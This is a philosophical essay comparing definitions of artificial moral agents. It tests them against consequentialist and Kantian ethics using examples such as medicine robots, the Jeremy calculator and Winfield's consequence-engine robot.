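The philosopher Anthony Beavers proposed the definition closest to the minimal one. Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, reports that Beavers rejected Moor's classes as too centred on humans and defined a moral agent as any agent that "does the right thing morally, however determined". He reserved the term "responsible moral agent" for one that is fully responsible and accountable.

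Beavers's definition differs from the minimal one in two ways. First, Beavers requires an agent to do the right thing, whereas Cervantes and colleagues require only that it be capable of doing so, and accept an agent that avoids doing wrong. Second, Cervantes and colleagues say that the behaviour need not rest on an ethical theory, but someone could still require good motives or understanding. Beavers rules this out with the phrase "however determined", which accepts right action whether it results from a lookup table, a lucky coin toss or a lifetime of moral reflection.

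Beavers himself warned that defining moral agents by their behaviour risks what he called ethical nihilism. If an agent only has to produce the right behaviour, then conscience, duty and free will are unnecessary. As White summarises the worry, they would be reduced to the agent's place in a chain of causes.

Beavers compares this with what has happened to the word "thinking". In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, he recalls Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. He argues that this came true partly because "thinking" had come to mean a kind of computation, separate from thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. "Moral" could narrow in the same way, until it meant only that a system produces acceptable outputs.

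This is a prediction about people, so it could come true even if Beavers' definition were coherent. The comparison is less alarming than Beavers suggests, because he can still say that his smart phone isn't wise and be understood, so the older concepts have survived at least that long. Herzog is more worried. He expects people to rely on moral machines to save time and money, and to lose interest in what goes on inside a moral agent as they do so. He cites Beavers both as someone who warned of this and as an example of it.

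According to White, Beavers regarded avoiding ethical nihilism as the "hard problem" of machine ethics. He proposed to solve it by rearranging traditional moral concepts to fit machines as well as people. That would make him a revisionist in Semler's terms, and one who was unusually candid about the drawbacks.

### Functional morality and ethical alignment

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* describes how Wallach and Allen rate AMAs on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations, instead of setting a single threshold. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy, in the sense that it works without supervision, but little moral sensitivity. A program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas may be fairly sensitive, but has no autonomy if it can only advise. Systems that respond to moral considerations in practice have what Wallach and Allen call functional morality. The term does not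 imply that they are moral agents in the way that people are.

Sensitivity is a more demanding requirement than good behaviour. A medicine robot that never contacted the nurse would behave perfectly as long as its owner refused only vitamin tablets. To test whether it was sensitive to danger, someone would have to vary the danger and see whether the robot's behaviour changed. The minimal definition requires this only if the domain includes drugs that are dangerous to refuse.

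Cave and colleagues distinguish two kinds of machine that people call ethical. In their definitions, as quoted by Herzog, ethically aligned machines act in accordance with "the interests and values of the relevant stakeholders", while machines capable of ethical reasoning run processes "concerned with solving ethical problems". A machine can be either without being the other. A cash machine that pays out correctly is aligned but does no ethical reasoning. A program that worked out what was right in order to do the opposite would be capable of ethical reasoning but not aligned.

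The minimal definition describes something close to alignment. The main difference is that Cave and colleagues refer to stakeholders' interests and values instead of morality. Interests and values are easier for engineers to investigate, but using them raises the question of whose are relevant. A debt-collection program could suit the lender and ruin the borrowers, so whether it counts as aligned depends on whether the borrowers are stakeholders.

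Even the reasoning half of the distinction does not require an agent to have an inner life. Herzog points out that Cave and colleagues mention the view that ethical reasoning requires understanding what is at stake, but then set that requirement aside. Their scheme therefore has no separate place for Moor's full ethical agents, which Herzog considers a loss. This simplification is reasonable for anyone building machines today, but it would be a serious omission in a theory of moral agency.

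### Moral agents in appearance

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, proposes that we look at how machines appear to us, since he thinks both sides have been asking about the wrong thing. The standard account requires moral agents to have mental states, but he objects that we cannot verify these in machines and that philosophers still argue about how we can verify them in other people. He also objects to Floridi and Sanders, who in his view lower the threshold for moral agency and so give up the intuition that humans have a special relation to morality.

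Coeckelbergh argues that in everyday life we hold people responsible because of how they appear and what it is like to deal with them, without first checking that they have minds. Even a court deciding whether a murderer was responsible can only reconstruct the crime and imagine the people involved. We treat pets in a similar way. He calls the agency we ascribe on this basis virtual agency, and the corresponding responsibility virtual responsibility. He holds that we are justified in ascribing both to machines to the extent that they appear similar to us, and that any blame should then be virtual as well.

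Coeckelbergh deliberately leaves open what moral status machines really have, so his account is not quite a definition of an AMA. It also depends on the impression a machine makes on people, whereas the minimal definition depends on how the machine's behaviour compares with a moral standard. The same program might be a virtual moral agent in a humanoid body but not in a grey box. A speed bump would not be one, because nobody experiences it as an agent, even though it influences drivers more reliably than most robots do.

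To show that appearances can mislead, White imagines a household robot that stops cleaning to rescue a neighbour's cat from a fire, and then another that starts the fire so that it can look like a hero. Coeckelbergh can say that some perceptions are more adequate than others, and that a witness who saw the robot light the match would have a better one. But a natural explanation is that the witness's perception is closer to the truth about the robot, and Coeckelbergh hoped to avoid appealing to that truth. In a later thesis on moral machines, Stenseke proposes a theory that connects accounts based on an agent's capacities with accounts based on human practices.

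### Reasoning as the requirement

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define AMAs in words very similar to the survey's, but with a different emphasis. They describe AMAs as "robots capable of engaging in autonomous moral reasoning" (quoted in Formosa and Ryan, *Making Moral Machines*). The robot has to reason about a situation without real-time input from a human user, and its reasoning has to aim at more than safety and security.

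Replacing "behavior" with "reasoning" excludes most of the machines that the minimal definition includes. A kettle with a circuit-breaker avoids hurting people, but it doesn't reason. The restriction suits van Wynsberghe and Robbins' purpose, which is to criticise the usual reasons for building AMAs. If every safe machine counted as an AMA, their criticism would also apply to safe machines, which they favour.

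Formosa and Ryan defend AMAs against this criticism, but they also reserve the term for machines that make ethical judgements and act on them. In their example, a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group, because its design treats maximising total happiness as right. They call this a simplistic utilitarian judgement and think engineers could probably build a basic version already. If counting pedestrians is enough, a reasoning-based definition is less demanding than it sounds. A stricter notion of reasoning would exclude the car, but would also make it harder to tell which machines qualify by observing them.

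### The definitions applied to five machines

Five machines serve as examples here. The first three are a cash machine that always pays out the right sum, an email filter that learns from its user's corrections and stays within an agreed error rate, and a fraud program that learns which messages persuade strangers to send money. The other two are two of the medicine robots, the duty-weigher, which weighs duties by strengths that engineers typed in, and the language-model robot. Both robots handle refusals reliably, but only the language-model robot talks with its owner, gives reasons for its reports and goes on learning from the nurses.

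In the table, "capable of" means "does reliably", "agent" has the engineers' loose sense unless a definition explains it, and Floridi and Sanders' conditions apply at the user's level of abstraction. Some entries are debatable, especially those about reasoning. The entries for the fraud program show most clearly which definitions use "moral" to classify and which use it to praise. The duty-weigher weighs one duty against another but fails Floridi and Sanders' test because it never changes its rules. The email filter passes, although it does not weigh duties at all.

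| Definition | Cash machine | Email filter | Fraud program | Duty-weigher | Language-model robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal definition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Floridi and Sanders | No, not adaptable | Yes, good | Yes, evil | No, not adaptable | Yes, good |
| Beavers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wallach and Allen: autonomy | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |
| Wallach and Allen: moral sensitivity | Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate or high |
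| Cave and colleagues: ethically aligned | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cave and colleagues: capable of ethical reasoning | No | No | No | Slightly | Probably |
| Coeckelbergh: virtual moral agent | No | No | Yes, if victims take it for a person | Only if it looks or acts enough like a person | Probably |
| Van Wynsberghe and Robbins | No | No | No | Yes, if weighing fixed duties is reasoning | Yes, if it reasons its way to its reports |

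## Consequences: when good outcomes are enough

Teleological ethics seems the easiest of the three traditions to combine with a definition based on behaviour. It judges acts by their consequences, so whether an act is right largely doesn't depend on whether a calculation, a list or an accident produced it. But moral agency is a property of agents, and teleological ethics offers less support for the minimal definition when the question is about agents rather than acts.

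### Whose ends count

"Teleological" comes from the Greek word for an end or goal, and it covers more than consequentialism. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, describes consequentialist theories as teleological, maximising and impartial, meaning that they judge acts by their results, require the act with the best results, and give nobody's interests special weight. Ethical egoism is teleological but not impartial, because it makes an act right if it serves the agent's own interests. Aristotle's ethics is teleological in a different way, because it starts from the goal of human life as a whole, but most people class it as virtue ethics.

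Writers on machine ethics tend to ignore these differences. The Andersons treat "teleological" and "consequentialist" as synonyms in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*. Rautenbach and Keet (2020) do the same in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, and they include egoism. Cervantes and colleagues list teleological ethics as an alternative to duty and virtue, so they presumably also mean consequentialism. If they meant "teleological" in the broad sense, Aristotle would belong under both teleological ethics and virtue.

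Including egoism makes a big difference to which machines count as behaving well. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a "chocobot" whose obese owner wants another batch of muffins. An egoist chocobot bakes them because they will please him, while a utilitarian one refuses because of the burden on everyone else's healthcare. The egoist robot promotes its owner's interests because it has no known interests of its own. By that standard, a program that defrauds strangers on its owner's behalf behaves well as long as the owner isn't caught. To exclude such a program, a defender of the minimal definition has to say whose good counts. The rest of this section assumes that everyone's does.

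### Why the mechanism drops out

In *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, Rosenqvist (2020) states a standard version of the theory, on which an act is right if and only if, and because, nothing else the agent could have done would have led to a better balance of pleasure over pain. The words "and because" mean that good results are what makes the act right, so the mechanism that produced the act doesn't affect whether it is right. Without those words, good results might be only a reliable sign of right acts, in the way that being male and over 45 was a sign of being a professor in Hansson's philosophy department.

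A mechanism can have effects of its own. Patients may distrust a robot that nobody can explain and stop telling it things. But a consequentialist counts these effects along with all the others.

However, Rosenqvist's formula applies only to things that act. Rain that ends a drought may produce a lot of happiness, but nobody thinks the rain did the right thing. Act consequentialism is a standard for judging an agent's acts, and it doesn't imply that anything with good effects is an agent. A defender of the minimal definition therefore needs a separate account of what an agent is, probably the engineers' undemanding one.

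### Mill on motives and intentions

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, separated the rightness of an act from the worth of the person who performs it. Some critics had complained that utilitarianism expects people always to act out of concern for the general good. Mill replied that they were confusing the rule of action with the motive for it. He thought people do ninety-nine hundredths of what they do from motives other than duty, and rightly so if the rule of duty does not condemn it. He wrote that "the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the action", although it has much to do with the worth of the agent. Someone who saves a drowning man does right even if he does it only in the hope of a reward.

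This seems to be what the minimal definition needs. A medicine robot that reports that a patient has refused insulin does the right thing, even if its makers programmed it to do so only because they feared lawsuits. Mill's remark about the worth of the agent doesn't weaken the definition much either, because a man who rescues people only for money may have little worth but is still a moral agent.

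The trouble comes from a footnote in which Mill answers the Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies. Davies had described a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him, and Davies thought it would be odd to call this rescue morally right. Mill replied that the rescue is only the first step of a far worse act, so the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in his intention as well as his motive. For Mill, the morality of an act depends on the intention, which is what the person wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it.

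Elsewhere Mill treats an action as an intention followed by its effect. If he is right, a robot without intentions produces effects but never performs an action, and so never performs a right one.

A defender of the minimal definition could try to infer intentions by watching behaviour for longer, but the tyrant would reveal his only if he lived to bring out the instruments of torture. If he died on the beach, he would have behaved exactly like an ordinary rescuer, and Mill would still judge the two acts differently. It is simpler to give up Mill and keep Rosenqvist's version of utilitarianism, which does not mention intentions. On that version, the rescue was right if the tyrant died before the torture began and nothing else he could have done would have turned out better. This view is consistent, though many people will find it hard to accept.

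### Lucky machines

Suppose a faulty medicine robot decides at random whether to report a refusal. One morning the man refuses a vitamin tablet, and the robot reports it. The nurse visits, expecting to find nothing wrong, and finds him having a stroke that nobody could have foreseen.

By Rosenqvist's standard the robot did the right thing, because the report actually produced the best result. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) instead define the right act as the one that will "likely result" in the greatest net pleasure. By that standard the report was wrong, because a visit about a vitamin tablet was likely only to annoy two people. Conversely, if a well-designed robot reports a refusal of insulin and the nurse runs over a cyclist on her way, the report may have been wrong by its actual results even though it was right by its expected ones.

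If whether an action is right depends on its actual results, nobody watching the robot can be sure at the time that it acted rightly, because the results go on for years. No manufacturer could promise that a robot would always act rightly, however good the machine. A robot can still be reliable, and requiring reliability excludes one that chooses at random. If each choice has two options and only one is right, a random robot has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten refusals right in a row.

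If expected results are what count, a defender of the minimal definition should use the expectations of a sensible person who knows what is on the label and in the man's medical records. An outsider can then work out the right act and check whether the robot performed it without looking inside the machine, and the verdict does not depend on luck. If the machine's own expectations counted instead, we would have to look inside it to find out whether it acted rightly, and we could not judge the fixed-rule robot at all, because it has a list of drugs but no expectations.

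### Jeremy and the medicine robot

Anderson and colleagues wrote a program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, to carry out what Bentham called moral arithmetic. The user lists the possible actions and the people each would affect. For each person, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, scored from 2 down to −2, and one of three likelihoods, scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If several actions tie for the highest total, it displays them all, because they are equally correct under the theory.

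A fuller version of the formula also includes how long the pleasure or displeasure lasts:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over everyone affected.

In the case of the medicine robot, suppose a report always gets the man to take his dose. He will very likely resent the intrusion for two days (−1 × 2 × 0.8 = −1.6), and the nurse will very likely have a slightly worse day (−1 × 1 × 0.8 = −0.8). A report therefore scores −2.4 for any drug. If the robot doesn't report, the nurse is unaffected, and the score depends on how missing the dose affects the man. The figures below are invented.

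| Refused dose | Effect on the man if the robot keeps quiet | Score for keeping quiet | Score for reporting | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tablet | None | 0 | −2.4 | Keep quiet |
| Hay-fever tablet | −1 × 1 day × 0.8 | −0.8 | −2.4 | Keep quiet |
| Blood thinner | −2 × 100 days × 0.2 | −40 | −2.4 | Report |
| Insulin | −2 × 10 days × 0.8 | −16 | −2.4 | Report |

Without duration in the calculation, reporting would score −1.6, while keeping quiet about the blood thinner would score only −0.4. The robot would therefore keep quiet despite a small risk of a catastrophe that lasts for months. Keeping quiet about insulin would also score −1.6, so Jeremy would display a tie.

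The fixed-rule robot, which has blood thinners and insulin on its list, does what the formula prescribes in all four cases without multiplying anything. According to act consequentialism, its reports are just as right as the calculator's.

The two robots act differently if the nurse is busy. Suppose the man refuses his insulin while she is with another patient, who would have an even chance of suffering badly for 30 days if she left. That adds −2 × 30 × 0.5 = −30 to the score for reporting, which falls to −32.4. Keeping quiet scores −16, so the calculating robot now keeps quiet, but the fixed-rule robot still reports. A consequentialist can say that the calculating robot is the better machine, but only because it behaves better here. If nurses were never busy, a consequentialist would have no reason to prefer either robot.

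Consequentialists distinguish a criterion of rightness, which says what makes acts right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing them. Calculating takes time and information, so following a good rule may produce better results. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes an imaginary medical robot, HedonMed, that calculates expected welfare when it can. If it predicts from its internal clock that it won't finish in time, it falls back on rules of thumb, as the philosopher R. M. Hare advised human beings to do. Della Foresta likewise allows machines to use heuristics, such as giving little weight to distant effects. So a consequentialist has good reason to accept the words "but not necessarily" in the minimal definition, since a machine will sometimes get better results without the theory in its code.

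It is less clear how much credit Jeremy deserves. Anderson and colleagues conclude that machines can follow the theory at least as well as people can, given the same data, because they do the arithmetic strictly and can be impartial. But Jeremy's users supply the data. Someone has to know that missing a blood thinner carries a small risk of a very long illness, and making such estimates is most of the work. Anderson and colleagues also don't think the theory is good enough, because it could permit killing one person to save five. On that view, a machine that followed Jeremy's formula perfectly would sometimes behave immorally. They went on to programs such as W.D., which weigh several duties.

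### The best act and the "at least" clause

In a maximising theory, every act that falls short of the best is wrong, so an agent can avoid immoral behaviour only by doing the best thing available. This makes avoiding immoral behaviour as hard as behaving morally, although the words "or at least" in the minimal definition suggest that it is easier.

If a medicine robot never reports anything, a maximiser must call its silence wrong when the man refuses his insulin, because staying silent is 13.6 units worse than reporting. The robot might still seem to avoid immoral behaviour in the everyday sense, since it never intrudes on anyone or hurts anyone. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* makes a similar argument against people who want machines not to act when ethicists disagree. Declining to act is also a choice with a moral side, as the debate about active and passive euthanasia shows.

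Maximising also has the opposite problem. The theory compares an act only with the available alternatives, so a machine that can do only one thing always does the best it can, and the most limited machines rate highest. Anyone who combines the minimal definition with a maximising theory must therefore also require the machine to have real alternatives.

One could lower the standard from "best" to "good enough", which economists call satisficing. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that machines may eventually have a single duty, to satisfice expected welfare. The paper counts a decision as adequate if it makes some people happier overall without making anyone unhappy. The robot's silence doesn't meet this condition, because nobody gains from it. Taken literally, the condition also rules out a report about insulin, because the nurse ends up slightly worse off.

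A numerical threshold would work better. If any act that scores −5 or more is acceptable, the robot must report refusals of insulin and blood thinners, but may choose whether to report refusals of hay-fever tablets. An act can then be acceptable without being the best, so "at least" makes sense. But nothing in the theory justifies setting the threshold at −5, and the same robot could count as immoral if someone raised it to −2.

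### The consequence engine

Jeremy only gave advice. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an early robot that acted on its own predictions. The researchers used e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots, and called the one with the ethical program A, after Isaac Asimov. Twice a second, a simulator called a consequence engine predicted what each of about 30 possible next actions by A would lead to over the next ten seconds, both for A and for any other robot nearby.

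Winfield and colleagues explain the idea with a human walking towards a hole. Each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| What the robot does | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Goes straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Goes ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stands still | 0 | 10 |

The robot does whatever is least dangerous for the human. If she is equally safe whatever it does, it protects itself. Here it moves forward and to the right, and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

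A robot that minimised total danger would do the same, since 4 + 4 is less than 10. But if the collision scored 7 for the robot, the total would be 11, and a robot minimising total danger would stand still and let her fall, while Winfield's would still go to help. His robot chooses acts by their results but does not add everyone's results together. This is sensible if damage to a robot matters only because repairs cost money.

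In the experiments, the hole was virtual and other e-pucks stood in for humans. A tracking system told A where everything was, and a laptop ran the simulations. There were three sets of trials:

- A alone, with the hole between it and its goal. A avoided the hole every time.
- A and a second robot, H, which could not detect the hole and was heading straight for it. A left its route and got in H's way, so that H swerved to avoid a collision and missed the hole. This worked every time.
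- A and two such robots, H and H2, which started equally far from the hole. In 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time.

A therefore rescued neither robot in about 14 of the 33 runs. In one of these, it detected both dangers, tried to deal with both at once, and was too late for either. The successes were partly luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment. A's simulator therefore sometimes detected one danger first, and A went to deal with that one.

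Whether the failures show that A was incapable of moral behaviour depends on the domain and on what "capable" means. If the domain includes only one robot in danger, A had a perfect record. If it includes two, A could rescue one but not reliably, since it saved neither in 14 of 33 runs. Some of those failures might be excusable if A could not have reached either robot in time. But Winfield and colleagues blame A's indecision, at least in the run they describe in detail. A consequentialist would too, because rescuing either robot would have been right and the only serious mistake was to rescue neither.

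Even a crude rule such as "help the one on the left" would probably have prevented many of the failures. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left such a rule out because they thought ethicists should help decide it. Their caution about whom to save is reasonable, but a consequentialist would consider any tie-breaker, even a coin toss, better than none. Under consequentialism, tied acts are equally right, and Jeremy could leave the choice to its user. A robot has to choose for itself, so its designers must add a tie-breaker that the theory does not supply.

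The 58% also depends partly on the laboratory conditions. With more precise starting positions, the same program would probably have made A hesitate more often and rescue fewer robots. A figure for A's reliability should therefore account for how much chance helped.

Winfield claimed fairly little for the robot. He described its ethics as consequentialist, but Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* includes the more cautious suggestion that it attends to one kind of moral consideration, which is much less than choosing the right action all things considered. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, denied that it was ethical in a sense an ethicist might accept, but added that "even minimally ethical robots could be useful". By a strict consequentialist standard, saving another e-puck doesn't make a rescue right, since an e-puck presumably feels nothing when it falls into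 a virtual hole. The successful rescues are evidence of what A would do if a person were heading for the hole.

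## Duty: acting in line with duty and acting from duty

A consequentialist can approve of a rescue without knowing why the rescuer did it. Immanuel Kant, the most influential deontologist, thought that an act's moral value depends greatly on the reason for it. The minimal definition leaves reasons out. Kant's theory counts against the definition, but not because a robot acts from the wrong motive.

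### The honest shopkeeper

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child. Honesty is good business in a busy market, and Kant thinks the merchant is honest only for that reason. His conduct conforms to duty, so it is not wrong, but it has no moral worth. An act has moral worth only if someone does it from duty, which roughly means doing it because it is right.

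Velleman contrasts a shopkeeper who gives correct change to attract customers with one who would prefer to shortchange them but doesn't, solely because it is forbidden. Both give the same change, as a cash machine would, but only the second shopkeeper's act has moral worth. Kant says that a man who helps people because he enjoys their happiness deserves praise, but that his acts have no moral worth either. If grief later deadens his sympathy and he helps anyway because he ought to, his help has moral worth for the first time.

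Kant is concerned partly with reliability. He calls the match with duty "contingent and precarious" when people do right for non-moral reasons, because the same reasons will often lead them to do wrong. The merchant, for example, might overcharge a tourist he will never see again. This concern about reliability is a weak objection to a machine whose makers can show that it always conforms to duty within its domain. The fixed-rule medicine robot reports every refusal of a drug on its list and has nothing to gain by skipping one.

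But Kant also has an argument that proof of reliability would not answer. He points out that good effects, including other people's happiness, could come from causes other than the will of a rational being. He places unlimited value only on the will itself, when respect for the moral law determines what it does. A medicine robot, a cause without such a will, may get a man to take his insulin as effectively as a conscientious nurse would, but on Kant's view her case has something of great value that the robot's lacks.

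### Permission, worth and being bound

The robot's acts have no moral worth, but this does not show that it isn't a moral agent. The merchant's honest prices have no moral worth either, and he is a moral agent. So is a merchant who cheats children. We need to ask separately whether an act is permitted, whether it has moral worth, and whether the moral law binds the agent, so that it has duties to keep or break.

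| | Does the conduct conform to duty? | Does it have moral worth? | Does the agent have duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant who is honest because it pays | Yes | No | Yes |
| Merchant who is honest because cheating is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merchant who cheats children | No | No | Yes |
| Medicine robot that reports correctly | Yes | No | No, on the usual reading of Kant |

Moral agency in the classifying sense belongs in the last column, but the minimal definition describes the first. A Kantian should therefore object that a thing can conform to duties it does not have. For example, a rock never steals, but nobody thinks it has a duty not to.

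Acts of moral worth would be a poor requirement for moral agency anyway, because we could not be sure that any human being met it. Kant admits in the *Groundwork* that it is "always doubtful" whether people who do what duty prescribes do it from duty (in the translation reproduced by Saylor Academy).

Some writers on AI confuse whether an act is permissible with whether it was done from duty. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, use Kant's merchant to explain what AI systems do. They class acts that merely conform to duty as "amoral", neither permissible nor impermissible. But if the merchant's pricing conforms to duty, it must be permissible. The comparison also gives the machine too much credit, since the merchant could have cheated and would have been to blame if he had.

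Kant says the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, not only humans. But in remarks that Manna and Nath quote, he also describes a "holy will", such as God's, which agrees with the moral law by its own nature, so it needs no commands and "ought" does not apply to it. A robot that cannot depart from its program resembles a holy will in that one respect. The philosopher Thomas Powers considered this an advantage of machines, because people suffer from weakness of will but a machine that has worked out what it ought to do does it. However, a holy will does right because it grasps what is good, and the robot does so because of how someone built it.

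Talbot and colleagues argue that deontology requires moral agency and so cannot apply to AI. Sanwoolu (2025) replies in *Kantian deontology for AI* that AI systems do lack the freedom and self-government Kant required, but that engineers can still use his principles by treating the systems as morally constrained instead of morally accountable. Parents do something similar when they train a small child to tell the truth before she understands why it matters. Both positions seem partly right. If a company may not deceive a patient, it may not deceive him through a robot either. Its engineers can fulfil that duty by constraining the robot, but the duty belongs to the company, not the robot.

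### Duties that a switched-off robot keeps

Many duties are prohibitions, such as not to lie, steal or kill, and a machine that does nothing complies with all three. Prohibitions therefore suit the negative half of the minimal definition much better than a maximising theory does. A maximiser had to condemn the robot that never reports anything, but a deontologist who recognised only prohibitions might have no complaint about it. Avoiding immoral behaviour would then be easier than doing good, as the words "or at least" suggest, but the drawback is that even a switched-off robot would count as behaving perfectly.

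Few deontologists recognise only prohibitions. Kant says that we have a duty to help others where we can, and doing nothing can violate it. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, sets out a logic for evaluating acts in which omissions can be causes, because failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally. If the medicine robot's standard includes a duty to protect the man's health, keeping quiet about insulin violates that duty, so the robot has to do something to avoid immoral behaviour.

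Kant's own test is better at producing prohibitions than duties to help. The best-known form of his supreme principle, the categorical imperative, requires us to act only on a maxim that we can also will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle someone acts on. *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* argues that if tests like this were the only standard, no maxim would be obligatory. For example, if the maxim "never report a refusal" fails the test, the robot may not follow it, but it could comply by reporting one refusal a year.

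When a maxim fails, its opposite isn't always a duty either. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of the maxim of buying clockwork trains but never selling them. Not everyone could live by it, since there would be nobody to buy from, but hardly anyone thinks that collectors have a duty to sell.

### One act, several maxims

Kant's standard example of a maxim that fails is getting out of difficulty by making a promise one does not intend to keep. If everyone did this, he argues, nobody would believe such promises, so the maxim would destroy itself. Olson writes maxims in the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. Olson adopts the view that an act is permissible if and only if it would still achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way.

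Because the test applies to maxims, watching an act may not show whether it was permitted. Suppose the medicine robot asks the man why he refused his tablet and promises not to tell the nurse what he says. One version of the robot will keep the promise. Another makes the promise only to get him talking, and will reveal his reason as soon as the nurse asks. If she never asks, the two behave identically. But if these robots have maxims at all, the second acts on the maxim of the lying promise. If every robot that wanted information did the same, patients would stop confiding in robots. The second robot's promise is therefore impermissible, even though the first robot may permissibly make the same promise in the same words.

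A defender of the minimal definition can reply that the nurse might ask, and the robots would then behave differently. If "capable of" means full compliance across a domain that includes her question, the deceitful robot fails. This reply works when different maxims lead to different behaviour somewhere in the domain, but sometimes they don't. Olson complains that rules about actions alone cannot distinguish a company that cuts pollution out of duty from one that does it for public relations. But both companies' maxims may well pass Kant's test, just as the merchant could still keep his customers if every merchant charged fixed prices. The companies would then differ in moral worth, which the definition was never meant to measure.

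It is harder to say what a machine's maxim is. According to Millgram, a maxim captures the agent's understanding of what he proposes to do and why. Mandle (2023), writing about people in *Maxims*, says that Kant's account of maxims remains obscure. The fixed-rule robot has a list of drugs and no understanding of anything. It would work the same way whether its makers wrote the list because they cared about patients or because they feared lawsuits. If the maxim is the makers', Kant's test applies to them, and testing the robot would require someone to supply a maxim for it.

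Sanwoolu asked a language model, Google's Gemini, to state as a Kantian would the maxim of Harry, a man who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first answer was that Harry was willing to use an inefficient oven even though this wastes energy, and it classified this maxim as one that could not be a universal law. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims for the same behaviour, Gemini's answer was that Harry used the oven because he could not afford a better one, a case it labelled "trickier".

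Sanwoolu argues that language models can do something equivalent to the judgement people use in forming maxims. That may be true, but the oven example also shows how easily someone could pick a maxim to get the verdict they want. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for now because of this danger. But in another of Sanwoolu's examples, someone has promised Toby $5,000 under duress, and a maxim about breaking promises that omits the duress would give the wrong answer.

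### Powers' Kantian machine

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considered how a computer could apply the categorical imperative. Rules appealed to him because computers can mostly handle them. His machine would take a maxim, universalise it, and classify the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The 2011 reprint, a book chapter, describes the puzzle as how to program computers that will "refrain from evil and perhaps promote good", which is close to the minimal definition with its two halves in the opposite order.

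Powers discusses three versions of the test. The simplest checks maxims only for inconsistency. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, he concedes that such a test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. It would then allow "I will sell the man's medical records to pay for my repairs", which contains no contradiction.

Another version adds common sense and lets the machine withdraw a conclusion when it learns new facts. Even the lying promise example requires this, because the argument depends on people ceasing to believe liars. Olson's logic also requires a lot of background knowledge, though none of it has to be moral. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson have since proposed Kantian rules written in a formal logic of obligation. McDonald (2022) objects in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* that applying such rules takes ethical insight.

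In Powers' last version, the machine checks each new maxim against those it has already accepted, much as people revise their beliefs. The order in which it considers them could then matter a great deal. A robot that began with "never disclose what a patient does in private" would reject "report dangerous refusals", while one that considered them in the opposite order would reject the confidentiality maxim. The robot needs a better reason for keeping a maxim than having accepted it first.

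### Tonkens' objection

Powers' machine would apply Kant's test without being free in Kant's sense. In 2009 Ryan Tonkens argued that Kantian ethics forbids building a machine that is a full Kantian agent, both rational and free. As White reports the argument, such a machine would have dignity, so people would have to treat it as an end in itself and never merely as a means. But engineers would be building it merely as a means. It would also be entitled to rights and a status like ours, which Tonkens assumes machine ethicists do not want to give it.

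Machine ethicists could avoid this by building a machine whose rules determine everything it does. Tonkens thinks this is what they really want, since a free agent can act wrongly and they want a machine that never will. But a machine like that has no free will, so he considers the project anti-Kantian.

White accepts that a true Kantian machine would deserve rights, and argues that we should grant them. He thinks engineers would not violate the categorical imperative by creating one, and may even be required to. The imperative forbids treating a person merely as a means, so parents can hope that a child will one day help on the farm if they also care about what she wants from life. Engineers could in principle treat a machine the same way, although care robots would be hard to sell if they were free to quit.

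In *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, Benossi and Bernecker deny that robots can meet Kant's standards, and add that we may prevent them from ever becoming moral persons. Constraining a system as Sanwoolu proposes would not violate its dignity, because a system that is not a Kantian agent has none.

Tonkens' objection does not undermine the minimal definition, which does not require freedom. If anything, it gives a Kantian a reason to prefer machines that merely act in line with duty. But it is awkward for anyone who offers the definition as an account of Kantian moral agency, because the perfectly reliable machines that best satisfy the definition are the ones Tonkens calls anti-Kantian.

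### Deontology without Kantian motives

Other deontologists, such as W. D. Ross in *The Right and the Good* (1930), separate the rightness of an act from its motive. On his view, someone who pays a debt only because he fears a lawsuit still does the right thing. Ross argued that we cannot choose our motives at will, so we cannot have a duty to act from a particular one.

Kant's theory of justice also requires less than his theory of virtue. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) argues that engineers should build machines around Kant's duties of right and leave duties of virtue aside. An act is rightful if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, so a merchant who honours a contract grudgingly can still act rightfully.

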